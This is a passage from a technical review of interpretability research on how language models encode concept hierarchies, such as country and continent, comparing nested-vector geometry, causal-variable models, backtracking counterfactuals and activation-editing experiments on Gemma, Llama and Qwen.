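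Edits to the continent work less well. Adding Asia − Europe twice to an activation that favours France, (1, 0, 0, 0), gives (0, −1, 1, 1). Japan and China are tied, as they should be, but France still leads Germany by 1, as it did before the edit. The edit does not remove the part of the activation that distinguishes France from Germany, although that part has no use in Asia. Nesting therefore does not rule out impossible combinations, such as Asia plus what distinguishes France from Germany, and an edit to the continent must also remove the old detail.

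Based on their theory, Park and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods look for "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal", which are cleanly separated and just as easy to interpret as "animal", "mammal" and "bird". The vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap heavily, so a method that looks for each of them separately may have trouble telling them apart. The vectors for France and Europe in the example also overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

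### Tests on WordNet

To test the theory, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of categories. They selected the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, counting plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They estimated each concept's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the concept's words have values similar to each other and different from those of other words.

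Park and colleagues first tested whether such vectors exist. For each concept, they fitted the vector to 70% of the words and tested it on the other 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for words that do not. The held-out words averaged close to 1 for most concepts, and random words averaged close to 0. They then gave each word the vector of another word, chosen by shuffling. The held-out words now averaged close to 0, so the original result depended on what the words mean.

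They next added a vector for a contrast between two parents and measured the effect on that contrast and on a contrast between two children of one of the parents. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change in log odds over all word pairs.

| Parent contrast | Change | Child contrast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
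| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170, while the odds of a reptile word over a mammal word hardly change on average. Individual pairs vary more, and a shift of one standard deviation, 1.22, changes the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile more than threefold. The vector for "animal" therefore makes some animals more likely relative to others, even though it does not do this for either group as a whole. The test is also less demanding than it may seem. The changes are the same for any text and follow directly from dot products between vectors, so the test did not require running the model on a prompt. Park and colleagues also fitted these vectors to all of the words, including those on which they measured the changes.

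To test hierarchical orthogonality, Park and colleagues compared each parent's vector with the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. The cosine was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, as the theorem predicts. Because even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in 2,048 dimensions, they repeated the comparison with a randomly chosen concept in place of the parent. The cosine was then far from 0. Subtracting an unrelated vector from the child's leaves a difference that points partly away from that vector, so the cosine is near 0 only if the child's vector contains the parent's.

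When Park and colleagues used every word of each concept, the right angles appeared even with shuffled vectors. A concept's vector is close to the average of its word vectors, and averages over nested lists tend to produce right angles even when the words are unrelated. For example, nesting the list "dog, sandwich, running" inside a longer list that adds "France, scientist, diamond" would produce them just as nesting mammals inside animals does. Park and colleagues therefore drew 70% of the words independently for each concept, so that the child's list no longer lay wholly inside the parent's. The original vectors still gave cosines near 0, but the shuffled ones gave cosines of about −0.2, which is far from 0 in a space with so many dimensions. Park and colleagues conclude that the right angles reflect meaning, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that they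 appear practically everywhere, even where they should not.

Two further results support the theory. The right angles disappeared without whitening, so the choice of inner product matters in practice as well as in the proof. Concepts that are close in WordNet also had similar vectors, and shuffling removed this similarity for siblings such as mammal and bird, which share a parent but no words. The similarity in Gemma is separate evidence that related concepts have something in common, because right angles alone do not guarantee that siblings are similar. In the four-country world, for example, France and Germany both contain Europe, yet their dot product is 0 because the details that distinguish them cancel what they share.

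The results were similar for verbs, and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B. However, WordNet is not a perfect tree because some concepts have several parents, and Park and colleagues used only one parent for each of these.

### Where the theory stops

Moving from France to Germany leaves the reading for Europe unchanged, but it can change the probability of a European country. If we consider only these four countries and start from an activation that gives each a probability of 0.25, adding Germany − France leaves the reading for Europe at 0 but raises the probability of a European country from 0.50 to 0.61. This is because, under the softmax, Germany's probability rises by more than France's falls. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem, pointing out that constant differences in log odds do not imply constant probabilities, and shows that simple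 addition often shifts probability to unrelated words. For example, an edit that should turn "father" into "mother" after "He is my" can also make "friend" more likely.

Their remedy, *dual steering*, adds the vector to the model's predicted average word vector rather than to the activation. In the four-country world, this average is the list of probabilities. Adding 0.2 × (Germany − France) to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) gives (0.05, 0.45, 0.25, 0.25), and Europe stays at exactly 0.50. In experiments on Gemma-3-4B and an image-and-text model, dual steering disturbed other concepts less than simple addition did. Nested vectors can therefore be used for edits that keep the parent's probability fixed, but adding them to the activation does not always achieve this.

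Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects to treating a concept as only a set of words, because this leaves out the attributes that define it. Xiong instead gives each attribute a direction and a threshold, and defines a concept as the region where all its attributes exceed their thresholds. A bird, for instance, can fly, has feathers and lays eggs. An eagle can also hunt, so its region lies inside the region for birds. Xiong therefore nests regions instead of vectors. This also allows a concept to lie inside several others that do not contain one another, which a tree with one parent per concept cannot represent.

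The theory also applies only to concepts whose words are single tokens, the units in a model's vocabulary. Sakata and colleagues note that the theory cannot handle Babe Ruth as an example of a baseball player, because his name takes more than one token. They extend the study of hierarchies to such names and to a model's middle layers. Country and continent fit the theory only with some adjustment, because France is a part of Europe, not a kind of Europe. The vector for Europe in the example stands for "European country".

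The restriction to the output layer matters more for how a network links two attributes. Park and colleagues estimate the inner product from the word vectors, which works only for the final layer, and they do not determine the geometry of earlier layers. By the final layer, the model has already computed its answer. If it is about to complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe", its last activation must favour "Europe", whether or not it identified the country first. Nested vectors describe how the possible answers relate to one another, but they do not include a step that computes the continent from the country.

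## The case for separate variables joined by a rule

When a rule joins separate variables for country and continent, replacing France with Japan changes the continent because the rule runs again with the new country. Nested vectors don't have this step. The two attributes still depend on each other, but that dependence is in the rule, so a researcher can monitor each attribute separately.

### Independent mechanisms

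This approach comes from *causal representation learning*, a field that tries to recover, from raw data such as pixels, the variables that produced the data and the causal links between them. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, set out its aims. They describe the world with a *structural causal model*, which has one assignment for each variable:

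*X*ᵢ := *f*ᵢ(direct causes of *X*ᵢ, *U*ᵢ).

The symbol := means that the right-hand side sets the left-hand side, but not the reverse. The noise term *U*ᵢ stands for everything the model leaves out, and the function *f*ᵢ is called a *mechanism*.

Schölkopf and colleagues want the mechanisms to be independent, but not necessarily the variables. Changing one mechanism must not change the others, and knowing one must give no information about them. For example, forks and knives usually appear together, but a good representation may treat them as separate objects. Statistical independence is the special case in which no variable causes any other, and Schölkopf and colleagues point out that much work on disentanglement deals only with this case. By their standard, the total correlation of 1 bit between country and continent is not a fault.

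Independent mechanisms also carry over from one setting to another. Weather stations in Austria and Switzerland may stand at different altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both countries. The rule that assigns countries to continents is even more stable. Suppose one collection of texts mentions France, Germany, Japan and China equally often, while in another their shares are 25%, 25%, 40% and 10%. The probability that an Asian city is Japanese rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but the rule stays the same, so a network that has learned it could reuse it without adjustment.

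Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CausalVAE*, built such links into a variational autoencoder. Their encoder produces an independent noise value for each concept, and a causal layer turns these values into linked concepts:

**z** = *A*ᵀ**z** + **ε**, and therefore **z** = (*I* − *A*ᵀ)⁻¹**ε**,

where **ε** holds the noise values, **z** holds the concepts, and the learned matrix *A* gives the strength of each causal link. In their example, a lamp shines on a pendulum, and the lamp's position and the pendulum's angle determine where the shadow falls and how long it is. Changing the lamp in the representation changes the shadow, but changing the shadow leaves the lamp alone. A user can even remove the shadow from the picture while keeping the lamp and the pendulum.

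The causal layer can't fully represent determination, because every concept has its own noise term. Suppose there are two concepts, *z*₁ = *ε*₁ and *z*₂ = *az*₁ + *ε*₂, and both noise terms have a variance of 1. The correlation between the concepts is then *a*/√(*a*² + 1), which is 0.71 for *a* = 1 and 0.95 for *a* = 3 but never reaches 1. For *z*₁ to determine *z*₂, *ε*₂ would have to disappear. The general form that Schölkopf and colleagues use permits this, since a mechanism's output doesn't have to depend on its noise term.

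Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, restate the approach for statisticians. A change to one variable affects the variables that depend on it, while an intervention sets a variable to a fixed value and cuts its links to its own causes. They recommend building models with this structure from the start, because explanations of a finished network may not match what it computes. Their argument is about how to design models, so it isn't evidence that an ordinary language model contains a variable for each attribute or a rule joining those variables.

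### Cutting the link

The structural model for the four-country world has two assignments:

Country := *U*
Continent := *f*(Country).

To move a city from France to Japan, we replace the first assignment with Country := Japan, and the second then gives Asia. Moving the city to Germany instead gives Europe. All twelve moves between countries work this way.

To set the continent to Asia, we replace the second assignment with Continent := Asia. The continent then no longer depends on the country, which is still France, so the model describes a French city in Asia. We could reverse the rule and compute the country from the continent and a position within it. Setting the continent to Asia would then give an Asian country, but setting the country to Japan would leave the city in Europe.

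Cutting the link between two attributes makes sense when the dependence is causal. Altitude affects temperature, for example, but someone can heat a room on a mountain. France's continent follows from where France lies and how geographers divide up the land, so there is no causal process to interrupt. This dependence is *definitional*, in a broad sense that includes the relation between a part and a whole.

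The philosopher James Woodward has proposed a condition, *independent fixability*, that separates the two kinds of dependence. A set of variables meets it if each can be set to any of its values, whatever values the others take. Fork and knife meet the condition, since a table can have either, both or neither. Country and continent fail it because each country fits only one continent. The same holds whenever one attribute determines another that has at least two values. The condition amounts to the full grid of combinations that Roth and colleagues and Simon and colleagues assumed for their methods.

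Philosophers disagree about whether variables that fail this condition can ever belong in the same causal model. A property *supervenes* on others if it cannot change unless they do. Some philosophers argue that such properties cause nothing, but Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that their arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. Suppose we want to know whether being in Europe affects which tournaments a city's football club can enter. If we must hold the country fixed while changing the continent, we can never run the test, but this does not mean that the continent has no effect. Strict disentanglement likewise requires an edit to the continent to preserve the country.

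*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) adapts causal models to relations of this kind. Its example is total cholesterol, the sum of two types, LDL and HDL. A standard causal model cannot include all three variables and guarantee the sum, because it allows interventions that set LDL to 100, HDL to 50 and the total to 200. The paper adds constraints that exclude such settings, and a new operation that disconnects a variable from its causal equation. For a French city, one could set the continent to Asia and disconnect the country from its equation. The constraint would then limit the country to Japan or China.

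Both of those countries satisfy the constraint, and which one is chosen can matter. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts how researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested this with diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that a higher total increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. LDL is harmful and HDL is protective, so the effect depends on which of them a diet raises. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) makes the point formally, arguing that under one interpretation of interventions, no valid causal model contains only total cholesterol and heart disease. Setting a city's continent to Asia is ambiguous in the same way, because the effect on the local language depends on whether the city is now in Japan or China.

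### Backtracking to a country

We can also keep the rule and ask what must have been different for the continent to be Asia. Philosophers call this *backtracking*, and *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives a formal account of it. In its example, a court orders an execution, a captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. What would have happened if the first rifleman had not shot? On the interventional reading, his rifle might have jammed. The court's order still stands, so the second rifleman shoots and the prisoner dies anyway. On the backtracking reading, each step still causes the next, so the first rifleman can only have held fire because the court gave no order. The second rifleman therefore doesn't shoot either, and the prisoner lives.

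For a city's continent, only the backtracking reading gives a possible result, because the link between country and continent has nothing like a jammed rifle. Von Kügelgen and colleagues need one extra ingredient, the *backtracking conditional*, which gives the probability of each alternative set of background conditions in light of the actual ones. They then reason in three steps:

1. Keep only the pairs of actual and alternative conditions that fit both the facts and the supposed change.
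2. Add up the probabilities over the actual conditions, which leaves a distribution over the alternatives.
3. Apply the unchanged rules to the alternatives to predict everything else.

In the four-country world, the only background condition is the country. The actual country is France, and supposing that the continent is Asia leaves Japan and China as alternatives. If the backtracking conditional treats them equally, each has a probability of 0.5, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also suggest probabilities that fall off exponentially with distance from the actual conditions. If China counts as one unit closer to France than Japan does, China has a probability of 0.73 and Japan 0.27, which leaves 0.84 bits. The researcher has to choose the measure of distance, but France has zero probability under any choice because it is not in Asia.

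Backtracking gives no answer when a supposition contradicts the rules. Von Kügelgen and colleagues treat this as a limitation and sketch a way to combine backtracking with interventions. When attributes depend on each other by definition, it is an advantage, because a request for a French city in Asia should fail. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) obtains backtracking in a different formal framework by letting the background context differ in the closest possible world.

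People use both readings. In experiments reviewed by von Kügelgen and colleagues, people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, and most did not when asked about its effects. An instruction to "make this city Asian" may therefore leave unclear whether to change the country at all, as well as which country to choose.

Backtracking cannot show how a system computes its answers. Von Kügelgen and colleagues compare three models of two variables that always have the same value. In one, the first variable sets the second. In another, the second sets the first, and in the third, a common cause sets both. All three models give the same backtracking answers. Researchers also can't use backtracking to determine whether a network looks up the continent from the country or recalls it directly, so they have to intervene.

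If a network stores country and continent in different parts of its activations, a researcher can overwrite the continent with Asia and leave the country as France. The activations then describe an impossible place, but the network can still be in that state. The variables inside the network can therefore meet Woodward's condition even though the attributes they represent do not. An intervention that breaks the link between the variables can be a good test of how the network connects them but a poor way to edit what the network represents.

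### Correcting one concept

*Concept bottleneck models* shows a practical use for keeping linked variables separate. Its model first predicts a set of named concepts from an input, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. An expert can correct a wrongly predicted concept, and the model then recalculates the answer.

Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, point out that when an expert corrects one concept, typical models overwrite only that concept. If an expert tells such a model that a patient smokes, its estimate of the patient's lung cancer risk stays the same when it should rise. Likewise, a model that wrongly places a Japanese street in France would still list Europe as the continent after an expert corrects the country to Japan.

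Chen and Zhao compare their method with five others. The original concept bottleneck model, CEM and NPC change only the corrected concept. SCBM represents all the concepts with one joint distribution and updates the rest by conditioning on the correction, so information can pass from cause to effect or from effect to cause. C²BM passes corrections along a causal graph.

Their own model, CNPC, combines two sources of evidence. A neural network estimates the concepts from the input. A *probabilistic circuit*, a network of sums and products that computes exact probabilities, works out how a correction affects the other concepts according to a causal graph. After a correction, the model weighs the two distributions as follows:

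*p*(**a**) ∝ *p*(network)^(1−α) × *p*(circuit)^α,

where **a** is a combination of concept values and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the circuit counts.

In the four-country world, correcting the country to Japan would make the circuit give Asia a probability of 1. Europe would then have a probability of 0 for any α above 0, whatever probability the neural network gave it. Correcting the continent to Asia would work less well, because the circuit treats the correction as an intervention and cuts the link between country and continent, so each country's probability in the circuit returns to 0.25. If the neural network gave France 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, then with α = 0.9 the combined model would still give France the highest probability, at 0.29 against 0.24 for each of the others.

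Conditioning would rule out France and Germany at once, and it seems the better choice here because an expert who corrects a concept is usually reporting what was already true of the input rather than changing the world. The experiments hardly test this difference, because Chen and Zhao correct concepts from the top of the causal graph down, so each correction can affect the concepts below it.

They used five datasets, and the table shows how CNPC compared with the other models after corrections.

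| Dataset | Concepts and answer | Ordinary test data | Altered test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Medical variables; shortness of breath | Slightly ahead | Not tested |
| Sachs | Variables in a biological signalling network | Slightly ahead | Not tested |
| MNISTAdd | Two handwritten digits; their sum | Ahead at every number of corrections | 23% ahead after one correction on upside-down images |
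| cMNISTAdd | The same task with coloured digits | Not tested | Ahead after corrections when the colours no longer match the digits as in training |
| CelebA | Five facial attributes; their combination | Slightly behind C²BM | 24% ahead after two corrections on upside-down images |

On ordinary data the models had similar accuracy, so passing corrections on made little difference when the neural network already predicted the concepts well. It helped much more when the network predicted them badly. Turning the images upside down reduced concept accuracy from over 92% to below 20% on MNISTAdd, and from over 85% to about 50% on CelebA. CNPC also had the highest accuracy after any number of corrections on images that Chen and Zhao had altered to mislead the network, although its accuracy started relatively low.

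Much of the gain on MNISTAdd comes from how Chen and Zhao built the dataset. The second digit is one more than the first in 80% of cases, with 9 followed by 0. Once an expert has supplied the first digit, a model that ignored the image and followed this pattern would get the sum right 80% of the time. The result shows how much a good rule can help, but the digits are only strongly correlated, and the first does not determine the second. The same is true of the facial attributes in CelebA, since a person can smile with or without lipstick.

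### Where the rule comes from

The main objection to this design is that someone must supply or learn the right rule. Chen and Zhao assume they have a causal graph and data in which every concept is labeled. They drew the graph for CelebA by hand, but suggest that language models could supply missing labels and that existing algorithms could infer a plausible graph. Yang and colleagues learn the graph but also need labels for the concepts.

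Learning the variables and the rule from raw data is harder. Data alone cannot identify the variables, as Locatello and colleagues proved for independent factors. Moran and Aragam add that several causal graphs may fit even the right variables. Researchers therefore need further assumptions or data from several environments, such as experiments that change one variable at a time. Even a suitable constraint may not be enough. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried causal constraints with several training tasks, including rebuilding the input and predicting its hidden parts. How well the constraints worked depended strongly on the task.

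Defenders of separate variables can reply that determined attributes are the easiest case. The rule from country to continent is a list with one entry for each of the 158 countries in *RAVEL*, and one correctly labelled city per country would be enough to fill it in, apart from the exceptions. The direction of the rule is also easier to see in the data than it would be for correlated attributes, because each country appears with one continent but each continent appears with many countries.

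Exceptions complicate the rule. If it assigns all of France to Europe, correcting the country of Cayenne to France would move the city out of South America, even if the model had correctly placed it there before. An error in the rule spreads to attributes that a model with unlinked variables would have left unchanged. In CNPC, no evidence from the input could reverse this if the circuit gave a French city in South America a probability of 0. A more careful rule would take the city as a second input or include a noise term for overseas territories. It would then be right about Cayenne, but the country alone would no longer determine the continent.

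An engineer building a model needs a rule that matches geography, but an interpretability researcher needs the rule that the network uses, if it uses one. Sakata and colleagues read the wrong country (India) for Leping but the right region. Applying a correct country-to-region rule to India would have made the region wrong too.

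## Does the nested geometry show anything about the network?

The right angles that Park and colleagues measured in Gemma are the main evidence that a trained network nests specific concepts inside general ones. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues dispute this evidence in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, arguing that whitening puts almost any concept vectors at nearly right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. If so, the same geometry should appear for meaningless categories.

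### Right angles for made-up categories

In the four-country world, whitening gave the countries the unit vectors **e**₁ to **e**₄, and Europe was the average of France and Germany. Suppose we ignore geography and call France and Japan "bleggs" and Germany and China "rubes", two labels that Golechha and colleagues use for arbitrary groups of letters. Then

blegg = (**e**₁ + **e**₃)/2 = (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), and
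France − blegg = (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0).

The dot product of the two is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so France nests inside the bleggs just as it nests inside Europe.

The same happens with any grouping. Suppose all word vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, and let **t** be the average of a general category with *N* words. Each of those words has a dot product of 1/*N* with **t**. The average **s** of any smaller group of them therefore also has a dot product of 1/*N* with **t**, and so does **t** itself. Hence

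(**s** − **t**) · **t** = 1/*N* − 1/*N* = 0.

Golechha and colleagues prove that whitening can make all the word vectors perpendicular if there are at least as many dimensions as words. Hierarchical orthogonality then holds exactly for every consistent scheme of categories, even if we replace the word vectors with random ones. It requires only that the general category's word list include every word on the specific category's list.

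Gemma-2B does not meet this condition, since it has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so the argument is approximate for models like it. Two random vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions have a dot product that averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, or about 0.022 for Gemma. Golechha and colleagues conclude that dot products between concept vectors are informative only if they are clearly smaller than this.

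They also ran Park and colleagues' code, with the same settings, on three controls:

- **Emotions.** They sorted words into six emotions, including joy and sadness. The words for joy scattered around zero along the direction for sadness, although one might expect opposites to have negative values.
- **Nonsense.** They made five categories of about a hundred unrelated words each, one of which begins "toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus, submarine". These gave the same right angles and also formed a simplex, as animal categories do.
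- **Untrained vectors.** They replaced Gemma's word vectors with random ones, and the right angles and polytopes for animals appeared again.

The untrained vectors are the most damaging control because they cannot reflect anything a network has learned. The emotions are less of a problem for the theory, because it gives every word outside a concept a value of zero for that concept, and "mirth" is as much outside sadness as "table" is. Golechha and colleagues object that if opposites look perpendicular, nobody can steer a model both ways along one direction. However, in the theory, subtracting the sadness vector from the joy vector gives a vector for moving from sadness to joy.

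The simplices are weak evidence either way, because a handful of random points in 2,048 dimensions almost always forms a simplex, just as three random points in a plane almost always form a triangle.

The plots that both groups used also have a problem. A reader of the critique pointed out that Park and colleagues had used the mammal words to estimate the directions for both "animal" and "mammal", so those words would score highly on both, whatever they meant. The nonsense plot has the same flaw, so neither plot could have come out very differently.

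### A test that can fail

Kiho Park's reply to the critique relies on the controls that Park and colleagues added in the later version of the paper. The control with random parents does not answer the critique, because we would expect a cosine far from 0 if unrelated concepts were perpendicular. If two perpendicular vectors have equal length, subtracting one from the other gives a vector whose cosine with the subtracted one is −0.71.

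The right angles for the bleggs depend on the nesting of the word lists, so the more important control breaks that nesting. With independent 70% samples of the words for each concept, shuffled vectors gave cosines of about −0.2, while the original vectors stayed near 0.

We can work out where the −0.2 comes from by assuming that there are *N* animal words and that the shuffled vectors are perpendicular and have length 1.

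1. The average of the animal sample has a squared length of 1/(0.7*N*), because the sample contains only 0.7*N* words.
2. Its dot product with the average of the mammal sample is about 1/*N*, because each mammal word has only a 70% chance of being in the animal sample.
3. The dot product of "mammal minus animal" with "animal" is therefore 1/*N* − 1/(0.7*N*) = −0.43/*N*, instead of 0.

This corresponds to a cosine of about −0.24 if half of the animal words are mammals and −0.16 if a quarter are. The cosine is negative because of peculiarities of the words in the animal sample, which cancel only if that sample includes every word in the mammal sample. In Gemma's real vectors, animal words have enough in common to outweigh those peculiarities.

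The reply therefore answers the claim that trained vectors behave no differently from random ones. Nonsense categories and untrained vectors both amount to random vectors grouped into lists, so they should fail this test as the shuffled vectors did. But passing the test requires only that words in the same category have similar vectors and that these similarities follow the hierarchy. Passing does not show why the vectors are similar or whether the network uses the right angles.

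### Geometry from word co-occurrence

Methods that give related words similar vectors are older than large language models. Word2vec, from 2013, gives each word a vector based on which words appear near it in text. Nava and Wyart (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that statistics about which words appear together are enough to produce a nested geometry.

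They start from the assumption that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often, after allowing for how common each word is. For example, "tree" and "plant" appear together more often than "tree" and "organism". In symbols,

*P*ᵢⱼ = *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ [*C*(distance between *i* and *j*) + *ε*ᵢⱼ],

where *P*ᵢ is the frequency of word *i*, *P*ᵢⱼ is the frequency of the pair, *C* is a function of the number of steps between the words in the hierarchy, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is a fluctuation that the theory ignores.

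Nava and Wyart checked this on English Wikipedia, counting words up to 16 positions apart and giving closer pairs more weight. They measured each pair by

*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / [½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)],

which is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance would predict and positive if they do so more often. The average of *M* fell roughly exponentially with distance. In their fitted curve, each extra step divides it by about 3.4.

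Word2vec training makes the dot product of two word vectors approximate *M*, so the vectors reflect the hierarchy. For the four countries, *M* might be 1 for a country with itself, 0.5 for two countries on the same continent and 0.1 for two on different continents. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of variation among the four vectors, and its eigenvalue measures how much they vary in that pattern.

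| France, Germany, Japan, China | What the pattern separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Nothing | 1.7 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Europe from Asia | 1.3 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | France from Germany | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | Japan from China | 0.5 |

Nava and Wyart prove two theorems about larger trees in which each branching splits in two. Both theorems cover the general words as well as the most specific ones.

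The first theorem shows that if *M* depends only on distance, each pattern must either depend only on a word's level in the tree or separate the two sides of one branching and be zero elsewhere. This follows from symmetry, since swapping the two branches below any word leaves all the distances unchanged.

The second theorem orders the patterns by eigenvalue. If *M* is positive and falls with distance, the pattern with the largest eigenvalue has the same sign everywhere. Among the patterns that separate branches, the main pattern for a higher branching has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the main pattern for a lower branching. The vectors therefore separate broad categories before finer ones, just as the table separates continents before countries.

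The example also has the right angles. If Europe is the average of France and Germany, the dot product of France with Europe is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The squared length of Europe is also 0.75, so France − Europe is perpendicular to Europe. For the bleggs, both numbers are (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55, so the right angle appears again.

The eigenvalues do distinguish the two groupings. The pattern that separates the continents has an eigenvalue of 1.3, while the one that separates bleggs from rubes, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of 0.5. So in this example, the real hierarchy can be seen in how far apart the groups lie, but not in the right angles. If the country vectors were exactly perpendicular and equally long, every eigenvalue would be 1, and the eigenvalues would no longer distinguish the groupings either.

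Nava and Wyart tested the predicted order on real vectors. They sampled 15-word trees with three levels of branching, up to 5,000 for each root word, from 11,735 WordNet concepts that each had their own single-token noun in Gemma's vocabulary. They then compared the leading patterns in the real vectors with those in the theory, using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement. Word2vec vectors agreed with the theory much better than shuffled ones did, for many root words. Gemma 2B's word vectors did too, and the conclusions were similar without whitening. Golechha and colleagues' objection to whitening therefore does not apply to this result.

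Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' test, including the independent 70% samples, on vectors they built from the fitted curve alone. The cosines were again close to 0, though not exactly 0, and moved well away from 0 for random parents. So the geometry can pass Park and colleagues' strictest control without any language model.

This shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce the geometry, at least in a simplified model. The exact theory covers word2vec and regular trees. Nava and Wyart excluded ambiguous words and leave the training of language models as an open problem. Their conclusion that usefulness does not cause the geometry goes further than this evidence, because a cause that is unnecessary in a simple model may still operate in a large one. The origin of the geometry also does not determine whether a network uses it. Gemma could have acquired it from word statistics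 and then come to rely on it.

### From word vectors to activations

Testing whether a network uses such a geometry requires looking at its activations, which word vectors may not reflect. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether whitening helps to transfer a concept's direction from one language to another. They also tested a control that stretched space by the same amounts as whitening, but along random directions. Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, whitening beat no whitening 50.3% of the time, and the control did so 51.0% of the time. The choice of directions therefore made no measurable difference. But because whitening itself barely helped, this result is little evidence about whether whitening suits hierarchies.

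Acharya and colleagues also compared concept directions in final-layer activations with the spread of the word vectors. On average across 17 models, half of a concept direction's squared length lay in the lowest-variance directions, which together account for only 7% of the variance among word vectors. For random directions, the figure was 24%. Differences between word vectors, by contrast, lay mostly in the high-variance directions. These results are compatible with Park and colleagues' theory, in which whitening changes word vectors and activations in opposite ways. But researchers cannot assume that a direction found in the word vectors will also appear in the activations.

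Sakata and colleagues worked with activations from the start. Their method, *Linear Hierarchical Encoding*, has four steps:

1. For one step up the hierarchy, such as from city to country, take the child's activation **s** from a middle layer and the parent's activation **o** from a later one. In Llama 3.1 8B, these were layers 12 and 21 of 32.
2. Measure how small changes in **s** alter **o**, and average over eight examples to get a linear map, **o** ≈ *W***s** + **b**.
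3. Run the map backwards, using only its strongest directions, to find the direction in the child's activations that corresponds to each parent.
4. To change a parent, subtract the old parent's direction from the child's activation at every layer and add the new one's.

Accuracy measures how often the directions identify the correct parent, and causal success measures how often the edits work. Sakata and colleagues kept only examples that a model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, and they tested the maps on branches of the hierarchy not used for fitting. For example, they fitted the maps for places on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

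The table gives accuracy followed by causal success, on examples that all four models answered correctly.

| Model | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
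| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

The accuracy of these directions is a poor guide to whether edits along them will succeed. In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the right parent for 80% of organisms, but edits succeeded only 12% of the time. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind this model's answers may not be linear.

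The results also depend on how the direction is found. For persons in Llama 3.1 8B, using the average activation of a parent's children as the parent's direction gave an accuracy of 0.47 and a causal score of 0.10, compared with 0.89 and 0.65 for Linear Hierarchical Encoding. An edit may therefore fail because the researcher has the wrong direction, even if the network does use some direction for that parent.

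The causal scores also depend on the prompt and the choice of examples. When Sakata and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice format with sentences to complete, such as "Osaka is part of", the causal score for locations in Llama 3.2 3B rose from 0.62 to 0.83. The score for the simple average rose more, from 0.43 to 0.74. For research topics, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.12 on the shared examples, compared with about 0.35 on the larger set that it could answer by itself.

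Both scores were highest when the reversed map used about 150 to 250 dimensions, while the models' activations have 3,072 to 5,120. Hierarchical information thus seems to occupy a small part of the space. That part still has far more dimensions than the one direction per concept that the simplest version of the linear representation hypothesis might suggest, though the maps serve many parents at once.

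Sakata and colleagues then applied maps from one domain to another, for example from persons to places. Accuracy often stayed fairly high, but edits worked much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. Yet the directions for different domains formed similar shapes. The measured difference between shapes averaged 1.88 between two hierarchies and 4.87 between a hierarchy and nouns from ordinary text. Two hierarchies can therefore have similar shapes in the activations even though an edit that works in one fails in the other.

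The activations also don't nest as neatly as Park and colleagues' theory requires. The maps classified a dolphin as a cetacean and then as a fish, just as they placed Leping in both India and Eastern Asia. If the direction for cetaceans contained the one for mammals, a strong reading for the first should come with a strong reading for the second. But each level has its own map, so some of these contradictions may be errors in the maps rather than in the network.

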